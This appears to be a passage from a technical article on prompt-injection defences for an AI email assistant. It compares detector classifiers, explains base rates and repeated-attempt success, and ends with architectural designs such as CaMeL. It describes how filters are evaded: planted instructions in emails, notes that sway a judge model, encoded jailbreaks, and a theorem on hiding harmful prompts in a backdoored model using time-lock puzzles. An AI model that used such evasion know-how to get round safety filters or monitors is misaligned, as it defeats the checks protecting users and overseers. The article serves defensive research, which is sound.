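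A filter may also have no information about the assistant's tools. A request to forward the salary files matters much more if the assistant can send email, and that information is in the tool descriptions given to the model. Meta's classifiers can't represent these descriptions, which Fomin calls "an architectural constraint, not just a training-data gap". They also can't represent conversations in which the user and the assistant don't simply take turns. In an agent's conversation they rarely do, because tool calls and results come in between.

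To test the detectors from Protect AI and deepset on such conversations, Fomin flattened each one into plain text and put a label before every turn. The detector receives the whole exchange, but an email can contain the same labels, so the detector can't reliably distinguish a line the user typed from one that only carries the user's label.

A detector that receives more context may still use it poorly. In Fomin's tests, Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge, caught only 21.5% of attacks planted in tool results, far fewer than the probe on the same model. Still, developers can close most of these gaps with ordinary engineering. Model Armor already accepts much longer inputs than Prompt Guard 2, and vendors could train a classifier on a format that includes tools.

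### One sentence from three people

Suppose the email assistant reads "forward the invoice to accounts". The user might have typed it. Dana might have written it in an email, after the user told the assistant to do whatever Dana asks about invoices. Or a stranger might have written it in an email.

| Who wrote it | What the assistant should do | What a filter would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Forward the invoice | That the text came from the user's request, not from a retrieved email |
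| Dana | Forward the invoice | What the user said about Dana, and whether Dana really sent the email |
| A stranger | Mention the request to the user, but not act on it | What the user asked for, and that the sender has no authority |

The user's own request is the easy case because the application can identify the text the user typed. To judge Dana's email, the filter needs to see an instruction that the user may have given last week in another conversation. It also needs the mail server's confirmation that the sender's address is genuine, and even that wouldn't show whether somebody had taken over Dana's account.

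The stranger could be a supplier with a real invoice who wrote the sentence as a courtesy to a human reader, or a fraudster hoping that the accounts department will pay a false invoice because a colleague forwarded it. If the user asked only for a summary of new mail, the assistant shouldn't forward the invoice in either case. But if the user asked it to send all suppliers' invoices to accounts, it should forward the invoice if it is genuine, and a filter would need the company's purchase records to check that.

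A classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in all these cases, because the score s(x) depends only on the text x. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 identical emails with this sentence, and 10 of them are attacks. Training that minimises the cross-entropy loss pushes the score towards 10/1,000, or 0.01. A threshold above 0.01 lets all 10 attacks through, and a threshold at or below it blocks all 1,000 emails. A million examples would give the developer a more precise estimate of the share of attacks, but the classifier still couldn't separate the attacks from the legitimate emails. Real emails differ in ways that give some clues, though an attacker can copy a real supplier's style.

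### Detectors that read the user's request

Some newer detectors take the user's request as a second input. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts a text into one of three classes by comparing it with the instruction that should take priority over it, which for an email is the user's request. A misaligned text contains an instruction meant to override the request, an aligned text contains one consistent with it, and the remaining texts contain no relevant instruction. For example, a grammar tool's output might tell a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. This instruction is aligned because it helps with the user's task, but a detector that flags every instruction would block it.

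AlignSentinel uses the attention weights a language model computes while processing the user's request and the email. The model has L layers, each with H attention heads that compute separate weights, so each pair of an email token and a request token has L × H weights. These measure how strongly the model connects the two tokens. In the more accurate version of AlignSentinel, a small neural network processes each pair's weights, averages the results over all pairs, and outputs a class. Misaligned instructions tend to have weaker attention to the user's request.

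In tests of indirect injection across eight fields, including messaging and shopping, this version missed at most 1% of injections in any field and raised almost no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of the injections, partly because Meta designed it to find explicit attempts to override instructions. Jia and colleagues also trained the detector on four of the fields and tested it on the other four, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It still missed at most 1% of injections.

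These results may overstate how well the detector works, because GPT-4o generated the examples in all eight fields, and those examples could share the kind of shortcuts that Fomin found. The detector also did well on benchmarks from other researchers, which is more reassuring. Against an attacker who used gradients to revise each text, it missed slightly more injections, but the revised texts also hijacked the model much less often. The attacker's search was fairly short, at only 50 steps per text.

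AlignSentinel should handle the stranger's sentence well if the user asked for a summary, since forwarding an invoice isn't part of summarising. But if the user asked the assistant to deal with the invoice, the sentence is consistent with the task no matter who wrote it. The three classes describe how an instruction relates to the user's request, but not whether its author was allowed to give it.

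Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, judge one sentence at a time. Their detector, CAD, represents sentence j by two vectors:

- φ(sentence j)
- φ(request + email) − φ(request + email without sentence j)

Here φ is an encoder. The second vector measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and the email taken together. The sentence about the invoice should change that meaning less after a request about invoices than after a request to list the day's appointments. A small classifier takes both vectors as input, and the application deletes any sentence the classifier flags.

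Liu and colleagues compared CAD with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more complicated tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and AutoDojo adapted the attacks to each defence.

| Defence | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
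| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 49.7% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |

CAD stopped more attacks than PIGuard, let the agent complete more tasks, and added almost no running time. AgentDyn is a fairer test than AgentDojo, because a language model wrote CAD's training data from examples in three of AgentDojo's four environments. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded about half as often against CAD as against PIGuard. However, the attacker had no access to CAD or its scores, and PIGuard did much worse in other studies once the attacker had that kind of access to it.

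If an attacker works an instruction into a sentence that the user needs, CAD can remove the instruction only by deleting the whole sentence, including the useful information. Liu and colleagues lowered attack success further by training CAD on reworded injections. This reduced utility only slightly in the banking environment, but in one built around the software site GitHub, it prevented many tasks from being completed and lowered attack success only a little.

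*AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a language model the user's task, the untrusted text and the agent's response, along with written rules for what counts as an injection. One rule exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. This would let the assistant follow Dana's sentence, but a stranger can also claim that a step is required, and the language model has to assess that claim using text the stranger wrote. AlignSentinel, CAD and *AgentWatcher* all give the detector the user's task, but none gives it a separate, verified record of who wrote each sentence. The mail server could supply part of that record.

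### A theorem about fast filters

Even a filter with all the relevant text may not have time to work out what it means. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that somebody could build a language model, and a program that writes harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from harmless ones.

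The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't help. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known design in 1996. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder from dividing by n, the product of two secret primes.

Suppose n is 55, r is 2 and t is 10. The ten results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 2¹⁰ by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 leaves 24, and dividing 2²⁴ by 55 leaves 16. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small. But if n has hundreds of digits and t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings, one after another. Nobody has proved that the solver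 has no faster way, but cryptographers' decades of experience suggest there isn't one.

The exact theorem says that there is a constant ε between 0 and 1 for which the following holds. Let λ be the security parameter, which sets the size of the cryptographic numbers, and let t be any number of steps from a polynomial in λ up to 2^O(λ). Let M be any language model that takes O(t) steps per token. Let G be any program that writes harmless prompts, provided that it runs in polynomial time in λ and its prompts are varied enough. Then for any suitable list of short harmful prompts, there exist a model M′, which takes poly(λ) · O(t) steps per token, and a prompt-writing program G′, which also runs in polynomial time, such that:

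1. If G′ hides a harmful prompt m from the list, M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to m.
2. On prompts from G, M′ behaves just as M does, except with a probability that shrinks as λ grows.
3. If the repeated-squaring puzzle is secure, no filter that runs in o(t^ε) steps can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G, except by a margin that shrinks as λ grows.

The expression o(t^ε) means the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε. The margin is the filter's detection rate minus its false-positive rate. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful prompts would therefore have to block nearly 90% of harmless ones too.

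The construction relies on the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. G′ encrypts the harmful prompt with the solution to a puzzle, which produces a string that looks random. It uses this string in place of G's random numbers, so its output reads like any other prompt from G. M′ recovers the string from the words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the harmful prompt. If the result matches nothing on its list, M′ answers the visible prompt as M would. The filter can also recover the string, but it can't tell the string from real random numbers without doing far more computation than it has time for.

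### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that some model M′ defeats every sufficiently fast filter. It doesn't prove that the model in a particular email assistant can be attacked this way, because that model may not recover hidden strings and solve puzzles before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it suggests that there will always be a way through any such filter.

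Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ may behave in a contrived way, but point out that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example, attackers used a flaw that had seemed artificial to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. Such cases are a good reason for caution, but they aren't evidence that models like M′ are in use.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a conference, has a stronger reply, which is that an outside body that can't inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, and one counterexample is enough to rule that out. This applies to a regulator who has to approve models from many companies. But a developer who has chosen one model only needs a filter that works for that model, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

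Real filters may also be too slow for the theorem to apply. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take well under a million steps. A filter a thousand times faster than the model would still take a billion, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. The theorem also gives no value for ε, so a developer can't use it to calculate how large a filter has to be.

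Ball and colleagues added small experiments in 2026, using 1,097 jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 66–88% when the researchers rewrote them in simple codes. ShieldGemma, a similar filter from Google, let through 79% in plain text and 78–92% when encoded. These results show that filters can fail on text they don't decode, but they only weakly support the theorem, because a short program could undo most of these codes and Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models it was protecting.

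### Using a filter as capable as the model

The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that can take as many steps as the model, because such a filter can also solve the puzzle. A developer could use a second copy of the assistant's model as the filter, much as PromptArmor did with GPT-4.1. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability. This goes further than their theorem, which doesn't rule out filters that are faster than the model but too slow for the proof to cover.

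Cost and delay are the obvious objections, as they were for PromptArmor. Ball and colleagues note that even the largest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

They also ask how a developer would make sure such a powerful filter was itself safe. Part of the answer is that a filter needs no tools, so an attacker who sways it can't use it to get the salary files, as they might with the assistant. But a wrong verdict still lets the attacker's text reach the assistant. A judge has to read the attacker's words, and Biswas found that a note addressed to the judge could change its verdict. More computing power also wouldn't let the filter determine whether the user had authorised Dana.

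Even a filter more powerful than the model can fail if somebody has built a secret key into the model. In two further theorems, Ball and colleagues let the attacker use either the same key or a matching public one, and proved that no polynomial-time filter can then detect the harmful prompts. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles, but they require a model built to help attackers. A developer who trusts the model's supplier can probably disregard them, but they are more of a concern when the model comes from an unknown source.

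Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, including filters slower than the model. For the proof, they construct both the model and the measure of harm, so that nobody can recognise the harm in the time available. They point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is often easier to recognise in the email assistant's calls to its sending tool than in its prose, because a fixed rule can check the recipient.

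## How many errors can an application afford?

Most of the email assistant's mail is harmless, so most of a classifier's alarms can be false even when its error rates seem good. An attacker can also keep sending emails until the classifier misses one. How much these errors matter depends on how common attacks are, how often an attacker can try, and how much harm each error does.

### Why most alarms are false

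Suppose the classifier checks a million texts, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 90% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of about 4,090 alarms, or 2%, are real. This share is the classifier's precision:

precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × q)

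Here b is the share of texts that are attacks, t is the detection rate, and q is the false-positive rate. Catching every attack would raise precision only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be real attacks, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one harmless text in 11,000.

The result changes a lot if attacks are more common. If 1% of texts were attacks, about 69% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. Published counts of real-world attacks are too rough for a developer to know which attack rate to use.

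Shire and Kim did this calculation for the detectors they trained for PIDS-Bench. When one text in ten is an attack, 89% of their best detector's alarms are real. This falls to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. The same detector has an F1 score of 0.988 on their ordinary test. F1 combines precision with recall (the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Slightly more than half of the texts in that test are attacks, which keeps precision high. If one text in 1,000 were an attack, the detector's F1 would be about 0.13.

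Low precision is a particular problem if somebody has to review the alarms. Reviewing 4,090 alarms at two minutes each would take 136 hours and find 90 attacks. An application that drops flagged emails avoids this work, but its users lose 4,000 harmless emails, often without knowing it.

### Judging detectors at very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PromptShield* that the base-rate problem means a usable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. They doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use, so they compare detectors at false-positive rates of 1% and below. They trained their own detector, also called PromptShield, from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The last two columns below apply its results to the million texts in the example.

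| False-positive rate | Attacks PromptShield caught | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 |

At the strictest setting, PromptShield would miss more than half of the attacks, and over 90% of its alarms would still be false. Older detectors did much worse. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, whereas Meta had reported 71% on its own data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, none of the older detectors caught more than 9.4% of attacks.

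AUC, the usual summary measure, can hide these differences because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. Prompt Guard had a higher AUC than the early version of PIGuard, 0.874 compared with 0.765, but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Jacob and colleagues also trained a small DeBERTa encoder on PromptShield's data. Its AUC was 0.976, close to the larger model's 0.998, but at the same 1% false-positive rate it caught only 43% of attacks, less than half as many as the larger model.

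The comparison probably favours PromptShield, because its training and test attacks share several templates, although the linking phrases differ. Jacob and colleagues also set every detector's threshold on the test data, and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. They left out tool calls and longer conversations, so the results may not apply to an email assistant.

A developer who wants a 0.1% false-positive rate also needs tens of thousands of harmless emails to set the threshold, preferably from the application's own users. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one false alarm at that rate, far too few for a reliable estimate.

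### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some users will get far more false alarms than others. Li and Liu built a test called NotInject to measure how often detectors flag harmless text that contains words common in attacks. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attack datasets than in harmless ones. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed the irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless texts, 113 each with one, two or three of the remaining words, and Li and Liu checked them by hand.

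They also ran the detectors on attacks and on harmless texts from other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Other harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| deepset's detector | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI's detector | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
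| PIGuard, early version | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard passed only three of the 339 harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 passed 338, but it also let through most of the attacks. PIGuard did about as well as GPT-4o in a small fraction of the time, though it flagged about one in seven of the other harmless texts.

PIGuard's result on NotInject may be too favourable. The language model that wrote the NotInject texts also wrote the training texts added to correct PIGuard's bias against single words. Texts in both sets contain one, two or three suspicious words, so the training texts probably resemble the test closely.

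Newer detectors raise fewer false alarms on NotInject. Biswas used thresholds that flag 1% of the harmless deepset prompts. At those thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% of NotInject, the smaller one 13%, and Protect AI's detector 46%. A developer who relied on the 1% figure would have greatly underestimated the false alarms on NotInject.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers for harmful content on NotInject. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own classifier, flagged none. These low rates don't mean that injection detectors have solved the problem of false positives, because a classifier for harmful requests is unlikely to react to words like "ignore".

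### PIDS-Bench and questions about security

A language model wrote the NotInject texts to include particular words. PIDS-Bench also includes harmless prompts from public collections, chosen because they discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors on 3,918 ordinary texts and five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts on security and related topics, of which 872 came from public collections and 600 were new
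- 405 attacks disguised by character tricks, such as replacing letters with numbers or lookalikes
- 2,000 texts from medicine, law, finance and computer code, half of them attacks
- 1,998 reformatted texts, half of them attacks
- 2,297 texts that represent six types of attack more evenly, along with harmless prompts

They trained three of the detectors themselves: a model that counts words and word pairs, and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four were ready-made. The table gives results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, except for the last two detectors, which use their default setting.

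| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Public security prompts flagged | New security prompts flagged | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% |
| Word-counting model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% |
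| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.3% |

The F1 scores favour the first three detectors, which were trained on similar texts, but those detectors flagged a large share of the harmless security prompts. DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts but nearly a third of the security prompts from public collections. The word-counting model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking.

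None of Shire and Kim's three detectors had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-counting model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

Moving the threshold helps so little because most scores are extreme. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.1 or lower and 32% a score of 0.9 or higher. This is also why its best threshold could range from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs while F1 hardly changed. Developers should still choose a new threshold after retraining a classifier, because the old one may not suit the new scores.

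More training data helped mainly with prompts that resembled it. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security language, similar in style to the test prompts they had written. On those test prompts, DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, and DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2%. On public prompts, DeBERTa's rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, and DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%. Adding 419 examples instead of 100 made no clear difference on public prompts. A developer who tested only on prompts they had written themselves would wrongly conclude that retraining had solved the problem.

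Phrasing seems to account for some of the remaining errors. DeBERTa flagged 59% of public prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as telling the model to play a role, and 25% of the others. It also flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 5% of those from Databricks' Dolly collection.

Shire and Kim didn't test whether extra examples from the same kind of source as the public prompts would help. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) took a similar approach, training a detector on examples written for particular contexts. They report that it missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms on their context-specific tests. A developer could include harmless messages from the application's own users in a detector's training data.

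On the other stress sets, DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial language, but only 43.5% of those in computer code. The word-counting model caught 92% of the code attacks, but flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts.

The detectors Shire and Kim trained handled the disguised attacks well, but their training data included the same kinds of disguise. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32% of the disguised attacks, but it caught just 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so the character tricks explain little of its poor result. On the set with six attack types, DeBERTa and DistilBERT caught about 96% or more of each type.

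Reformatting harmless texts caused many more false alarms. The changes included wrapping a text in JSON (a data format that tools often return), surrounding it with other text, and adding an official-looking opening. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the reformatted texts. They came from the harmless security prompts, which were already difficult, but DeBERTa had flagged 38% of that full set before reformatting. Developers should test a classifier on text in the exact format the application will give it.

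Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult texts, so these rates don't estimate how many false alarms ordinary users would see. Suppose 2% of a typical user's emails resemble the public security prompts and the rest resemble the ordinary test. DeBERTa would then flag about 1.8% of that user's harmless mail. For someone on a security team, with half their emails about such topics, it would flag 16%.

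### One attempt or many

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has the same probability p of getting past the defence, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one attempt in ten gets through, an attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. If the success rate falls to 1%, the attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance. That may deter someone who writes each email by hand, but not someone with software that writes and sends them.

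Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier both give results from Gray Swan's tests for one and for several attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer without added safeguards. These tests are of models, not of classifiers alone, but their results can be compared with the formula.

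| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but greatly overstates the success rate for 100. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on half the targets succeed 20% of the time and attacks on the other half never succeed. The average success rate is still 10%, but after ten attempts the attacker has succeeded against only 45% of targets, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

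Resending the same email also helps an attacker less than the formula predicts. A classifier gives identical text the same score each time, so if it blocks an email, it will keep blocking it until someone changes the classifier or its threshold. But the protected model's output is partly random, so an email that passes the classifier may fail once and work the next time.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested injections on a small Qwen model with no classifier in front of it. The most effective type worked about half the time. By the paper's calculation from these results, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.8% of the time if each used a different text of this type, compared with 93.6% if all ten used the same text. Adding an instruction to the prompt to ignore injections lowered the 99.8% only to 99.5%.

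An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises with each attempt. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore suggests testing agents with repeated attacks. In NIST's experiments, repetition raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. A developer who knows only the single-attempt rate can't work out the risk from a persistent attacker.

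### Why a second classifier may miss the same attacks

Adding another classifier helps less if both miss the same emails. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the probability that an attack gets past two layers:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and 1% of attacks get past both layers. That rises to 4.6% if ρ is 0.4, and to 10% if the layers always miss the same attacks, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

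Shared training data can produce this correlation. If one classifier misses the polite office note because the note lacks the usual attack words, a second one trained on the same attacks will probably miss it too. Many developers use the same public datasets, so a second classifier from another company may have the same weaknesses.

Biswas's results show how little stacking detectors might help with unfamiliar attacks. The three detectors missed 104, 104 and 145 of the 150 hijacks hidden in documents. Between 53 (35%) and 104 (69%) of the hijacks must have got past all three, depending on how much the misses overlapped.

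Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on an agent's actions make the same errors. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. They would have jointly missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they jointly missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text patterns and one judge jointly missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

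A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. Extra patterns cut the fixed rules' miss rate on harmful actions from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses, but they caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Fixed patterns aren't always a useful layer to combine with others, either. They missed 52.9% on one outside set of actions. None of Yang's tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks.

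Shared training is one possible reason for the overlap. Another is that some attacks are hard for any detector to recognise. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that difficulty explained much of the overlap between jailbreak defences, most of which shared no training data.

Adding layers can also cause more false alarms. If two classifiers each flag 0.4% of harmless emails and rarely flag the same ones, an application that blocks whatever either one flags will block nearly 0.8% of harmless emails. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a stack of seven defences wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% they had predicted from testing each defence separately. A developer therefore has to test the complete stack on both attacks and harmless text.

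### What an error costs in three applications

In a simple chatbot, the user supplies all the text and the model has no tools. Jacob and colleagues point out that users are unlikely to attack themselves, so nearly every alarm is false. A missed injection usually affects only the person who wrote it, while a false alarm blocks a legitimate question. The developer could reasonably leave the injection detector off, unless the model's instructions contain secrets.

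Companies that provide models to many developers have a harder choice, because the same detector may have to handle both chat and text from applications. Training PromptShield on chat examples reduced its false alarms on chat, but at the strictest threshold, the share of attacks it caught in application text also fell from 70.9% to 53.7%.

In a document search, one question can cause several false alarms. If the application retrieves ten documents per search and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of documents, about 10% of searches will lose at least one. The user may get a confident answer without knowing that the most relevant file is missing. The loss can also be permanent, since a classifier that wrongly flags a security policy will flag it every time someone needs it.

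Some detectors have false-positive rates well above 1% on documents. Protect AI's detector flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables at the threshold Biswas had set on short prompts. *PIShield* (2025) reports extremely high false-positive rates for DataSentinel and two other detectors on long texts. A missed attack can also be serious, because it may put false information in the answer or leak data through an image or a link, as EchoLeak did. Showing the user which documents the classifier has removed would make its false alarms less harmful, if the display contains no active links or images.

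A missed attack can do the most damage when the agent can make payments or send messages. NIST recommends looking at results for individual tasks because the harm depends on the task as well as the success rate. According to Weights & Biases, attackers in NIST's experiments were much more successful at making an agent run a malicious script than at some less harmful tasks. Averaging these results would understate the danger.

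False alarms add up in agents too. If an assistant reads 30 emails for one task and the classifier flags 0.4% of harmless ones, about 11% of tasks will include a false alarm. The harm depends on whether the application discards the email, stops the task or asks the user. Discarding whole tool outputs can make an agent fail many of its tasks, as the tests with Prompt Guard showed.

A developer can compare the cost of false alarms with the losses the classifier prevents. In the example with a million texts, the classifier blocks about 44 harmless texts for every attack it catches. Suppose each false alarm costs a dollar of the user's time and a fraudulent payment costs $10,000. If the model would act on 30% of the attacks it reads, preventing one fraudulent payment costs about $148 in false alarms. If it would act on only 0.2%, Opus 5's single-attempt rate in Gray Swan's test, preventing one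 costs about $22,000. That is more than the payment itself, so the classifier isn't worth using at that threshold.

If 1% of texts were attacks instead of 0.01%, the cost with the stronger model would fall to about $220, and the classifier would be worthwhile again. A developer can better estimate the real share of attacks by running the classifier for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then checking a sample of the texts it flags and a larger sample of those it passes.

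## What do architectural defences guarantee, and at what cost?

An attack that a classifier misses does little harm if the application can't do what the attacker wants. Architectural defences limit what an application can do even after an injection has hijacked its model. Some come with proofs, which classifiers lack, but the proofs cover only certain kinds of harm. Agents built this way also usually complete fewer of their users' tasks.

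In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that, in all such designs, untrusted text an agent has read must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so they describe six patterns for agents that do less.

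### Fewer privileges and human approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. An email assistant asked to summarise new mail, for example, can run without its sending tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that drops unneeded tools before it starts work. Successful injections on AgentDojo fell from 152 to 20.

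The strictest version is the action-selector pattern. The model only translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as showing a customer their last order, and never sees the result. Instructions injected into an email therefore can't affect the model, but an email assistant built this way couldn't summarise emails.

A developer can also require the user to approve every action that matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a fairly small burden on a desktop computer but a much larger one on a watch that the user talks to. They warn against skipping approval for emails to the user's coworkers, because an injected message could ask a coworker to ignore a security alert. Even a careful user can miss stolen data encoded in characters that the screen doesn't display.

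### A reader without tools

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A reader processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them.

Suppose the assistant needs an address from an email. The planner has the reader extract it, and the software stores the result in a variable. The planner can then write a call that sends a message to the address in that variable without receiving the address itself. The software fills in the address only when it executes the call, so nothing in the email can give the planner a new instruction.

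An injection can still hijack the reader and make it return the attacker's address. The map-reduce pattern reduces this risk by giving each document its own reader and restricting what that reader can return. If the assistant were collecting this month's invoices, each reader would return only whether its file is an invoice. An injection in one file could get that file wrongly included, but it couldn't affect how the assistant treats any other file.

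### Fixing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. An injected calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness if it must choose its actions before reading any emails, because the right sequence of actions seldom depends on what an email says. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent has to see the data before choosing its actions. Only 5% of tasks in Workspace, the office environment, required this, compared with about 43% in Slack and 44% in banking.

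None of these patterns prevents injections that the user has pasted into the request, although the context-minimisation pattern helps with some of them. For instance, the application turns the request into a database query, then removes the original wording before the model writes its answer.

### Running Dana's request through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led AgentDojo, and nine colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the planner and reader with a plan written as a program, an approach Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, it also fixes a weakness of the two-model design by tracking every value the program uses. An interpreter runs the program and checks the values against security policies before each tool call.

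The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain. For the request about Dana's document, the planner might write this simplified program:

```
email = find_last_email(sender=dana, topic="budget")
name  = reader("Which document does this email mention?", email)
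file  = find_file(name)
send_email(to=dana, attachment=file)
```

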